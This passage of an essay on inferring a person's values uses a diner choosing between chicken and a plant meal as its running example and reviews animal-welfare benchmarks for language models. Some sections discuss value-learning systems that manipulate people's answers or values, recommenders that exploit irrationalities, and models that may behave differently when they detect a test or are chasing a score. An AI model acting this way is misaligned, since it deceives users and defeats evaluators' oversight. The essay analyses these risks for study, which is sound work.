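Ana's wishes about her own preferences can conflict too. *Learning (meta-)preferences* gives the example of someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If the largest slice weren't there, he would take the third-largest instead. Most people would say that an option he doesn't take shouldn't affect his choice among the others, yet most would also approve of his manners. Similarly, Ana might want to follow her principles at every meal and still approve of eating the chicken her grandmother has cooked. In the essay's simple model, a higher-level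 preference always overrules a lower one, and there are only three levels above ordinary preferences. This limit prevents an endless series of questions about which of her judgments should count, but the choice of three is arbitrary.

Armstrong later turned this approach into a research agenda, which the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) discusses. He wants people to supply the right assumptions and the system to do most of the inferring. The system would look for "partial preferences", the comparisons a person makes in her mental picture of a situation while holding everything else fixed. Ana makes one when she imagines the taste of the two dishes, and another when she imagines the farm. The system would estimate how strong each one is and add them up.

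Suppose it finds that the taste is worth 3.2 points to Ana, and that the suffering subtracts 1 point when she pictures it at noon and 5 in the evening. The average is 3, so the chicken is better by 0.2 points. Averaging over a short period gives too much weight to passing urges, while averaging over a long one leaves more room for her values to drift or for someone to manipulate them.

The system then adjusts the weights to reflect Ana's wishes about her own preferences. If she wants to be kinder to animals, it might raise the weight of the suffering by half, to 4.5, which makes the plant meal better by 1.3 points. If she wants to stop feeling guilty about food, it might cut the weight by a third, to 2, which makes the chicken better by 1.2 points. Under the agenda, unlike in the simple model, these wishes don't win automatically, so a vague wish to be kinder needn't overrule a strong love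 of chicken.

Many people endorse eating meat, and Armstrong would respect that in most cases. He says he isn't looking for a moral ideal, and that a selfish person will get a selfish utility function. But he would remove the effect of false beliefs. If Ana approves of her lunches because she thinks chickens barely suffer, the system records only that she would approve if chickens barely suffered. He would also break down vague terms such as "natural", which people often use to mean healthy, traditional or non-polluting. If Ana defends chicken as natural but mostly means that it's healthy, a healthy plant meal could satisfy her just as well.

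One objection is that this doesn't protect the chickens from someone who knows the facts and doesn't care. Armstrong replies that working out one person's preferences is a separate task from combining them with everyone else's, and that the second task could include every being that can suffer. Separating the tasks is reasonable, but a system that only plans Ana's lunches might never do the second one.

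A harder problem is that Ana may have no view about her own preferences until someone asks. She could say yes to "Would you like to care more about the chickens?" and also to "Would you like to enjoy lunch without guilt?" The two answers support different lunches, so whoever chooses the question can determine the result. The system can avoid this by relying on her behavior over the past year, which it can no longer influence, but the problem returns when it has to guess what she would have said if asked.

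Armstrong's main safeguard is to use only short hypothetical questions that don't put Ana in an unusual state of mind. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* also suggests that a relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than an insecure employee on stage in front of the whole office, so it would be better to ask Ana privately at home than in the lunch line. But neither safeguard helps if she can't see her own bias, and people often can't. If eating chicken makes her think less of chickens, as the experiments on beef and cattle suggest, she may sincerely endorse the distorted judgment.

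She may also object to the result simply because a machine has told her what she really wants. Armstrong suggests involving people in the process so that they accept the result more readily. He has also considered letting the system subtly steer people toward accepting the result once it is known to be safe, but a reader replied that anyone who discovered this would trust the system less.

### What other people would conclude

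Ana's friends interpret her behavior every day without a theory of preferences. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, another of Armstrong's essays, proposes that a value learner extract the assumptions people use to do this. For instance, people mostly agree about when someone is angry, and they mostly agree that being drunk makes a person less rational. Armstrong therefore calls value learning impossible in theory but doable in practice.

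Commenters on the essay objected that finding these assumptions is no easier than finding the values, since a system has to infer both from people. Armstrong agreed but thought both problems could be solved. He also pointed out that a system learns nothing about one person's values from another's, while a shared method of interpretation would work for everyone.

Evans and colleagues used human judges in this way for their agents with donuts and noodles. Unlike judges of Ana's lunch, those judges had no moral stake in the choices. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) gave each of 54 students one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally. In both,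 he acts on the feeling but wishes it would go away.

Under the endorsement rule, Jim's values are whatever he believes in, and the feeling he wants to lose is a bias. The students judged differently. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), their average rating was 4.4 for the statement that Jim actually values equality and 6.6 for the statement that he actually values discrimination. They were also more willing to say that his "true self", the person he is deep down, drew him toward equality.

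In another experiment, 139 adults read about an assassin or a robber who fails to do what he has decided is best. Their ratings of his weakness of will averaged 5.7 out of 9 when he decided to quit but committed the crime anyway, and 2.7 when he decided to continue but couldn't bring himself to do it. He acted against his own judgment in both cases, but participants were much readier to call this weakness of will when they disapproved of what he did.

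An earlier study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that judgments about a person's true self also vary with the judge's politics. Some participants read about a man who feels distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is acceptable, and others read about a man who is attracted to men but concludes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to see the accepting belief, but not the disapproving one, as part of the man's true self, while conservatives did the opposite.

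The finding has held up. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans. Participants again thought people who had changed for the better were showing their true selves more than people who had changed for the worse, though on one measure the effect was about half as large. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, reports that the link with participants' own moral and political views also reappeared, among both liberals and conservatives.

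None of these experiments involved meat, but someone who thinks it wrong to eat factory-farmed chicken will probably see Ana's concern as the real Ana and her noon lunches as weakness. Someone who sees nothing wrong with it has less reason to. Suppose every vegetarian judge calls her weak-willed and 40 percent of meat eaters do. In a panel of a hundred Americans, about five of them vegetarian, 43 would call her weak-willed, and the system would serve chicken. In a panel that was half vegetarian, 70 would, and the system would serve the plant meal, even though nothing about Ana had changed.

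Meat eaters also have a personal interest in the answer, because a judge who says that Ana's lunches go against her values may have to say the same of his own. But meat eaters won't necessarily be lenient judges. Many of Schwitzgebel and colleagues' students bought meat while calling factory-farmed meat unethical, and they might readily recognize weakness in Ana. To correct for bias, a system would have to ask judges about their moral views as well as their diets.

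If deciding what someone truly values is partly a moral question, the judges aren't making a mistake, but the system is learning the judges' ethics and presenting them to Ana as her own values.

A better reply is to ask judges only questions whose answers depend little on the judges' own morals. In the experiment about Jim, the students' ratings of his values differed between the two stories, but their ratings of what his feelings and beliefs drew him toward barely did. A sample of 54 is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that Ana's friends could help estimate whether she thinks of the birds at noon and what she believes about farms, which are questions about $d$ and $q$. They would be less reliable about $w$.

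The system also shouldn't rely on friends to report whether Ana is happier on days without chicken. In another experiment, Newman and colleagues described people who all felt good and were satisfied with their lives. On average, participants rated the happiness of those who lived morally at 6.3 out of 7 and the happiness of those who lived immorally at 5.2.

### How she reaches the decision

A system might also learn from the mental steps that lead to a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. The shared cards include a king and two tens, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he could hold. But he has been playing very confidently, as if he had them.

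Either of two short programs could be running in Alice's head. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both programs make her call, but she is trying to win if she runs the first and trying to lose if she runs the second.

Normally, we would find out what Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as after she glimpses Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* explains that this works only because we assume she resembles other people. By the impossibility theorem, an agent who wants Bob could act in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, but examining her program might still reveal the difference.

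Ana's noon lunches could likewise come from different calculations. Her brain might give the chicken 3.2 points for taste, subtract 1 for the suffering, and compare the result with the plant meal. Or it might start with the same 3.2 points but value her concern for the suffering at 5, cut that to 1 because she is hungry, and then subtract it. Both calculations give the chicken 2.2 points, but the first fits the weighed trade-off and the second fits weak will. If Ana is indifferent, there should be no concern to subtract, and if she is ignorant, her brain should contain a low estimate of the harm.

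The skeptic could accept that Ana's concern falls from 5 to 1 and still call the fall a correction of an exaggerated first reaction. An observer could test this by checking whether a sandwich at eleven keeps her concern at 5. If it does, the fall depends on her hunger and not on anything about the birds. The skeptic might reply that lunch matters more to a hungry person, but then the value she places on the taste should rise, rather than her concern falling, and the observer could check that too. The argument still assumes that hunger shouldn't change how much the birds matter to Ana. Most people would probably grant that, though no measurement can establish it.

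The observer also has to know what each signal means, a difficulty that philosophers and computer scientists call the symbol grounding problem. Alice's programs are easy to read because their variables have names like "card estimate", but the names don't establish what the variables represent, since a programmer could swap them and the program would run as before. An observer studying the brain doesn't have even these names, because the brain doesn't label its signals.

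Armstrong's approach is to check what a signal predicts in the outside world. If a signal in Ana's brain represents concern for the birds, it should respond to a dry report of lame chickens but not to a bloody, painless operation that saves one. If it represents squeamishness, it should respond to the operation but not to the report. A known weakness of the method is that, among the vast number of possible signals, some combination will match almost anything by chance. An observer would therefore have to choose the signal using one set of cases and test it on new ones.

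Even a signal that tracks suffering might not reflect Ana's own concern. A critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants* noted that when we think about other people, our brains also model their judgments. At the counter, Ana may be imagining what a vegetarian friend would say about the chicken. An observer could then find strong disapproval in her brain and wrongly attribute it to her.

The same critic expected most neuroscientists to say that they couldn't read such models from a brain and wouldn't be able to within ten years. Armstrong agreed that direct inspection was closer to science fiction for the time being. He thinks the definition is still useful because it explains when more easily obtained evidence fails. Ana's words are a good guide when they match her mental picture of the situation, but not when she has reason to lie about it. He also accepts that it is a normative assumption to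 treat the "better" and "worse" labels in a person's mental pictures as that person's preferences.

The four assumptions give the following results for Ana:

| Assumption | Verdict | Fact it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Her informed, calm preference is right | Plant meal if her informed $w$ is above 3.2, otherwise chicken | How her concern would change with each order of experiences |
| She decides what counts as a bias | Plant meal if she disowns her hunger, chicken if she disowns her reaction to films | What she would say to short, neutral questions, and whether false beliefs affect her answers |
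| Other people can tell what she values | Chicken or plant meal, depending on the panel | How far the judges' own views on meat affect their answers |
| Her decision process shows what she values | Plant meal if hunger cuts a concern worth more than 3.2 points | What the signals represent and what changes them |

### Norms in place of preferences

All these approaches aim to find a person's preferences and satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that aim. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. If they are right, Ana may be working out what to prefer each time she orders, rather than acting on one underlying preference that her morning and noon orders both distort.

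Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can always represent what matters to someone. The formula for Ana's lunch puts taste and suffering on one scale. A model that kept them separate would record that the chicken is better on taste and worse on suffering, and might leave the dishes unranked. They think reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other, as a driver may be when paying a toll to save ten minutes. Ana may refuse to say how much flavor would make up for a chicken's suffering.

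Under one proposal, an AI system would follow standards that suit its social role instead of matching preferences, much as people expect certain conduct from a waiter or a doctor. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate the standards, which could differ between systems. The proposal is offered as a direction for research, not as a proven alternative.

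The norms might require the canteen's meal planner to answer truthfully when Ana asks how the chickens lived, to avoid advertising the curry to her when she is hungriest, and to hold her to a morning order if she has asked it to. Otherwise, it would serve what she requests at noon. It could follow these norms without knowing whether her $w$ is 1 or 5.

But the planner can't avoid inference entirely. If Ana says "surprise me", it has to guess what she would like, and all four readings are possible again. The norms can also be as controversial as the preferences they replace. Ana's colleagues might disagree about whether the planner should mention the farm only when someone asks or print a description of it on every menu. That decision affects the chickens, but they can't take part in the negotiation, and most of the people who can take part eat chicken.

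## Acting on an uncertain reading and testing what a system has learned

When Ana tells her meal planner to surprise her, it has to put something on her tray, even if it's unclear which reading of her is true. It can still choose sensibly by working out how much better or worse off each dish would leave her under each reading.

### When to swap the chicken

Suppose the planner serves chicken unless it has a reason to swap it for the plant meal. Let $p$ be its credence, or degree of belief, that one of the readings that favor chicken is true. If one of them is, the swap costs Ana 2.2 points, and otherwise it gains her 1.8. The average gain is

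$$1.8(1 - p) - 2.2p = 1.8 - 4p$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below 0.45. A wrong swap costs more than a right one gains, so the planner has to be more than 55 percent sure that the plant meal suits her.

If the planner considers indifference, weak will and ignorance, and thinks them equally likely, then $p$ is one third and swapping gains Ana 0.47 points per lunch on average. If its designer adds the weighed trade-off as a fourth equally likely reading, $p$ rises to one half and swapping loses her 0.2 points on average. Adding a reading therefore changes Ana's lunch, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

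The designer could lengthen the list of readings again. Under weak will, Ana might judge at noon that the plant meal is better and give in anyway, or she might not think of the birds at all. If the designer counts these separately, there are five equally likely readings, $p$ is 0.4, and swapping gains 0.2 points. So equal credences aren't neutral, because they depend on how finely the designer divides the explanations.

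Credences based on evidence would be better. Green and colleagues found that attempts to persuade people barely change their meals, which is a reason to think plain ignorance is uncommon. If the designer gives ignorance 10 percent and each of the other three original readings 30 percent, $p$ is 0.6 and swapping loses 0.6 points.

The rule also assumes that a point is worth the same under every reading. We can't check this from Ana's lunches, because doubling all her values and halving the reliability of her choices doesn't change which lunches a reading predicts. If we do this only for weak will and ignorance, the plant meal is better by 3.6 points under those two readings. The threshold then rises from 0.45 to about 0.62, and with four equally likely readings the swap gains 0.7 points instead of losing 0.2.

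Money could put the readings on a common scale. If a dollar is worth the same to Ana whichever reading is true, her response to a surcharge shows how many points a dollar is worth under all of them. The dollar's equal worth is an assumption, but a plausible one, because the readings differ about chickens and not about dollars.

With four equally likely readings, a planner given the correct one would swap out the chicken in half of the cases and gain 1.8 points each time, for an average of 0.9 per lunch. Without that information, its best choice is to leave the chicken alone, which gains nothing. Over a year of two hundred lunches, the difference is 180 points, so finding out more is worth a few minutes of Ana's time.

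### Asking, informing and setting a default

The planner could ask Ana what she wants, offer her information, or change what she gets by default and see whether she changes it back. Any of these can also influence the answer.

Suppose the planner asks Ana, in neutral words, whether she would like plant meals more often. If she is weak-willed, she says yes 80 percent of the time. Under each of the other readings she says yes 20 percent of the time, even under ignorance, because the ignorant Ana prefers chicken given what she believes. Starting from four equally likely readings, a yes lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.29, and swapping then gains 0.66 points on average. A no raises $p$ to 0.62, so the planner should keep serving chicken.

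If the planner instead asks Ana whether she would like to help spare some chickens, she might say yes 80 percent of the time under every reading, perhaps out of politeness. Her answer would then tell the planner nothing about which reading is right, and $p$ would stay at 0.5. A designer who judged the planner by how often people accepted its suggestions would still pick this leading question, because the neutral one gets a yes only 35 percent of the time.

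Ana doesn't know what she has missed, so the planner can't identify her ignorance by asking what she wants. It has to offer her facts, and decide which ones and in what form. Footage might give her a new concern, while a page of plain figures is more likely to change only her beliefs. The most upsetting film will probably score highest if the designer measures success by the number of plant meals she eats afterward, but the page might do better if the measure is what she can correctly say about the farm a month later. Ana should be free to decline the facts, though if she does, the planner can't tell whether she is indifferent or would rather not know.

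A reversible default seems safer still. The planner enters the plant meal as her order, and she can change it to chicken with a tap. A wrong guess does her little harm, but her leaving the order alone is only weak evidence that she likes the meal. Suppose the bother of changing an order, or the chance of forgetting to, counts as 3 points against switching. With the plant meal as the default, her log-odds of eating chicken are $2.2 - 3 = -0.8$, so she eats chicken 31 percent of the time. With chicken as the default, they are $2.2 + 3 = 5.2$, so she eats it 99 percent of the time.

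Under all four readings, each default therefore seems to confirm that the planner chose correctly. The planner could alternate the defaults at random and average the two log-odds, but this only gives the 2.2 it already had from her ordinary lunches. If she does change the order to chicken, she may be indifferent, or she may be hungry and weak-willed.

A planner that learns its goal while it acts also has a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose it tries to maximize its own estimate of Ana's points, and the plant meal is worth 0 under every reading. It can serve her chicken worth 2.2 if it concludes that she is indifferent, but nothing better than the plant meal if it concludes that she is weak-willed. It would therefore score higher by asking questions that make her sound indifferent. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*,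 cite earlier work showing that algorithms which learn their objectives while pursuing them can have incentives to manipulate the learning. A designer can reduce the problem by scoring the planner on how well it predicts Ana's answers and by having someone else write the questions.

As a reasonable compromise, Ana could choose her own default order for the coming month at nine in the morning, with a page of facts available if she wants it. She could still change any order at noon. This gives more weight to her judgment when she is calm than when she is hungry, which is a normative assumption, but a milder one than the assumption behind taking the chicken off her menu.

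### When help overrides a person's values

Ads show how hard it is to separate help from manipulation. An ad can inform Ana and help her get what she wants, or manipulate her into buying something she doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann try to define the difference in terms of planners and reward functions. A complete reading of Ana also has to explain how she behaves after seeing a manipulative ad.

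An ad that changes what a person buys may have changed her values, which she now pursues rationally, or it may have made her act against values that stayed the same. Both explanations predict the same purchases. By Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behavior leads to high regret, as measured by that reward function. Whether the ad meets this definition therefore depends on which explanation we accept, and if the first is right, the ad did her no harm.

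Suppose Ana is weak-willed, so she loses 1.8 points with each chicken lunch. When she orders at noon as usual, she chooses chicken 90 percent of the time and loses 1.62 points on average. An ad that removed her remaining concern at the counter would raise her share of chicken to 96 percent and her average loss to 1.73 points. If she ordered at nine instead, her average loss would be only 0.25 points.

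So the ad is only slightly worse for Ana than an ordinary lunch, while the ordinary lunch is much worse than ordering early. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition has no natural zero point, so a system also counts as overriding someone if it could make her perfectly rational and doesn't. They also concede that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which are probably why most people would object much more to the ad than to a canteen that simply let Ana choose at noon.

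Without those ideas, a system that maximizes a person's values has a reason to take control from her. If the planner locked away the chicken, a weak-willed Ana would gain 1.62 points per lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as the dark side of an argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot serving human preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational human. The planner could also count the value Ana places on choosing for herself, and if that is more than 1.62 points, the planner should leave her alone. But it would have to infer this value too, and it can't do that from her lunches, because she has always been free to choose them.

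Even slight uncertainty about which values are Ana's own can give such a system an incentive to change them. Suppose the planner could make Ana love humming over lunch, so that humming was worth 10 points to her, and it assigns a 1 percent probability to this love being genuinely hers. Making her love humming then gains 0.1 points on average, and if the love isn't genuine, she loses only a little quiet.

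A system can also do harm with what it learns about a person's mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of a thousand videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that match the user's preferences to some degree, and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit irrationalities. The user is more likely to finish a video that closely matches them on either kind of feature, but benefits only from a match with their preferences.

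The recommender was designed to get the user to finish the video. When it had information about both the user's preferences and irrationalities, the user finished about 77 percent of the time and ended up about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. With a system that always picked the video the user would enjoy most, the user finished about 46 percent of the time but ended up about 3 points better off. Among the recommenders designed to maximize viewing, the one that began with only the preferences did the least harm, but its harm increased as it learned the irrationalities.

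Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system's knowledge of human irrationalities is more dangerous than its knowledge of human values, and that it should learn values directly instead of deducing them from biases and behavior. Their model partly builds in this result by assuming that tricks exploiting those irrationalities have no value to the user. But the mechanism is easy to imagine in the canteen, where a planner that earns a commission on chicken and knows that Ana feels only a fifth of her concern for animals at noon would send her a coupon at 11:55.

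Their advice is hard to follow here because a planner can't infer from Ana's lunches that she cares about the birds without estimating how much of that concern she feels at noon. An honest planner needs the same estimate to choose to ask her at nine. The planner's goal therefore matters more than whether it has learned her weakness. Gorman and Armstrong reply that designers will get the goal wrong at first and refine it by trial and error, so a system may be able to exploit people before it has the right goal. The canteen could limit the risk by blocking the planner from contacting Ana around lunchtime.

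### Whether the chickens' interests count directly

So far the birds have mattered only as much as Ana cares about them. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche (2021) argues that this is a mistake because, if animals can suffer, leaving their interests out of the values that AI systems learn is speciesism, an unjustified disadvantage based on species. Yet the Asilomar principles, which leading AI researchers drew up for beneficial AI, refer only to human values. A draft of the European Commission expert group's ethics guidelines included a passage on harm to animals, but the final version omitted it.

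On this view, the planner should add the bird's loss to its calculation. Let $h$ be the harm to chickens from one chicken lunch, measured in Ana's points and averaged over many lunches, since a single lunch may not change how many birds the canteen buys. Swapping then gains $1.8 - 4p + h$. With four equally likely readings, the planner should swap if $h$ is above 0.2. Even if it is certain that Ana is indifferent, it should swap if $h$ is above 2.2. A fairly small weight on the birds could therefore matter more than everything the planner has learned about Ana. But measuring a hen's suffering in Ana's points requires a much stronger assumption than comparing two readings of Ana.

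Someone also has to work out what the chickens want. Ziesche suggests using animal welfare science, which studies what animals seek or avoid and measures physical signs of stress. He would give AI systems the raw data instead of people's conclusions, because many people have an interest in eating the animals they are judging.

However, chickens' behavior raises the same problem as Ana's. Ziesche notes that animals may eat unhealthy food or scratch their wounds, so what they choose isn't always good for them. He suggests that an AI system could override such preferences by working out the animals' long-term values, as coherent extrapolated volition would for people. To do that, the system would need a normative assumption about which of a hen's choices are mistakes, and we can't ask the hen whether she endorses it.

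The obvious reply is that an assistant should serve its user, and Ana wanted lunch without moral supervision. If a company's planner served millions of people and gave chickens' interests whatever weight the company thought right, the company would be using its own ethics to decide what much of the country ate. Voters and legislators have a better claim than the company to decide how farms treat birds.

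But few people think that an assistant should serve its user however much that harms others. If Ana asked for help stealing a colleague's lunch, the planner should refuse. The dispute is over whether harm to chickens counts too. Ziesche uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of six things an AI system might follow: the user's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, or interests, or what the system morally ought to do. Gabriel favors the last, which is the only one that could protect the birds if Ana doesn't care about them. Whether it does depends on who defines morality. Gabriel's wording allows this to be the individual or society, and most of society eats chicken.

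Some advocates would go further than adding the birds to a calculation. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, published by the advocacy group Anima International, considers training AI systems to put a high value on animal welfare even when this conflicts with user satisfaction. In one example, a company's AI purchasing agent buys higher-welfare meat and eggs at a reasonable extra cost, or buys less of them.

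Whichever side is right, the planner should keep the two questions separate. It could tell Ana that it recommends the plant meal partly for the birds' sake, which would give her a chance to disagree that she wouldn't have if it added the birds' interests to its estimate of $w$ without telling her.

### What language models say and do about animals

Today a meal planner would probably be a language model, which picks up its own tendencies about animals in training, for instance from people's comparisons of its answers. Before letting the model order food, the canteen could ask it about animals, give it some test orders to place, and compare its answers with its orders.

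AnimalHarmBench, released in 2025, takes the first approach. It puts questions to a model, and another language model grades the answers for their treatment of animal welfare. The related benchmark ANIMA has 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). In one, a traveler can't decide between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) treats ANIMA as a new name for AnimalHarmBench, though other work lists them separately.

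The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* argues that such questions give away the answer the grader wants. People mostly write about treks and sanctuaries together when arguing that treks are cruel, so a model can answer well by continuing a familiar pattern. The newsletter also cites a review by Lukas Gebhard, which found that scores on an earlier version fell within an effective range of roughly 0.56 to 0.84. On that scale, a score of 0.7 is halfway between the worst and the best, rather than 70 percent of some ideal concern.

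*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. A user asked for an exciting experience in a particular place and didn't mention animals. The model then searched a list of six to eight options and booked one. In Seville, for example, the options were a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five others, including a flamenco show. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and scored each model 156 times.

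An agent that picked at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7 percent of the time, and the worst, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, did so only 19 percent of the time. In a second version of the test, the system prompt included a statement that the travel company favored experiences that were good for people, animals and places. The models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, or 48 on average.

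The low scores could reflect either disregard for animals or attention to the user's request, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two. They wrote the harmful option to be the closest match for the request, so an agent that only tried to please the user would book it often. They also don't yet know what human travel agents would book. A fairer test of Ana's planner would give it two dishes that fit the request equally well.

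The newsletter reports that models which condemned the elephant trek on AnimalHarmBench booked it in the travel test. This resembles the meat paradox, but the public can't check the individual answers because the travel results are restricted to keep them out of future training data. Across all ten models, the agents avoided the elephant rides 45 percent of the time.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models driving tractors in a simulated corn harvest would use extra fuel to spare animals. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. One briefing stated that their score depended partly on whether they behaved as a moral agent, but didn't define what that meant. A neutral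 briefing left this out.

| Model | Animals driven over, moral briefing | Animals driven over, neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Some models also drove over more animals when going around them took more fuel. The share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 17 percent when the detour took 1 unit of fuel to 38.7 percent when it took 8. But small changes to the instructions could matter as much as the amount of fuel. When the researchers removed four lines about how the tractor works, which didn't mention animals, Sonnet 5's rate at the standard fuel requirement fell from about 18 percent to about 3 percent.

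The models' actions here didn't match earlier findings about their written responses. In earlier work, models tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not harm to other animals. When driving the tractors, all nine models ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. This isn't an exact reversal, because the two studies group animals differently. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models avoided farm animals partly because they were the farmer's property. If so, a low kill rate doesn't measure compassion alone.

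The tractor test and the travel test also rank models differently. Of the four models tested on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at booking travel and worst on the tractor test. Several of the researchers behind both tests work for an organization that tries to make AI more compassionate toward animals. Both tests are artificial, and neither has a model order food, although the travel researchers mention meal planning as a possible next step.

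How researchers ask a model about its values can also change the measured gap between what it says and what it chooses. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 language models said about 16 general values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with what they chose in 3,000 written dilemmas. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between its stated ranking of the values and the ranking implied by its choices was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because only its firmer opinions then counted.

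When the models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they declined to choose so often. So a large gap may mean that a model acts against its stated values, or only that researchers forced it to state a preference it barely had. Ana's canteen has a similar effect, because she has to pick a meal, and her tray shows a definite choice even if she barely had a preference.

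### Reading a gap in a model

Suppose the canteen's model writes that animal suffering matters and then fills the menu with the cheapest chicken. It may be indifferent to animals and have learned to give answers that graders like. It may give animals some weight but give the budget more. It may have a concern for animals that ordinary instructions override. Or it may lack facts about the supplier. These are the same four readings as for Ana, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, even a complete record of the model's answers and orders couldn't show which is true.

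Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the tractor illustrate the difficulty. Its log-odds of driving over an animal fell by 7.2, from about 4.1 under the neutral briefing to about −3.1 under the moral briefing. Perhaps the model values an animal's life at 7.2 points but ignores it until something mentions morality. Or it may place no value on the animal and value a good morality score at 7.2 points. Brazilek and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning fits both explanations equally well.

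Further tests help only up to a point. With its reasoning switched off, Haiku drove over 94.3 percent of the animals even under the moral briefing. This looks like weak will, as if the model had forgotten its concern for the animals because it had no time to think. But a model that cared only about its score might also need to think before it realized that sparing animals would count as moral. When the researchers told Haiku outright that they were scoring its treatment of animals, it drove over only 0.4 percent of them, which also fits both explanations.

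Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. For the travel test, another model searched 3,120 transcripts for signs of this and found none. However, the newsletter reports that during the test's development, at least one model noticed that its search results were out of date. The automatic judge missed this, and a person found it by chance.

Experimenters can test a model in ways they can't test Ana. They can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point and change one sentence, whereas Ana will still remember the film the next time they test her. With some models they can also look at the internal calculations, though they would still have to work out what each signal represents.

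For many purposes the canteen only needs to know what the model will order, not what it values. The newsletter's suggestion to treat a model's behavior as a set of habits that depend on context, not as the product of general values, is sensible for testing menus. But the readings can predict different behavior in untested situations. A model with a real but neglected concern for animals might spare them whenever its input includes a reminder of them, while a model that optimizes for a good score might do so only when there are signs that it is being scored. A reminder in the instructions could be enough to fix the first model, but the second would need more training.

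The canteen should also test what its planner infers about people. Designers could simulate four versions of Ana, one for each reading, who all choose the same lunches at noon. A planner that served all of them chicken would lose 0.9 points per lunch on average, and one that served all of them the plant meal would lose 1.1. Because the four can't be distinguished by their noon lunches, a good planner would ask a question or look at morning orders before assigning high confidence to any one reading.

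To score the planner, though, the designers have to decide which lunch is better for each simulated Ana. If they decide that the weak-willed Ana is better off with a plant-based lunch, the skeptic will mark the same planner wrong for serving her one.
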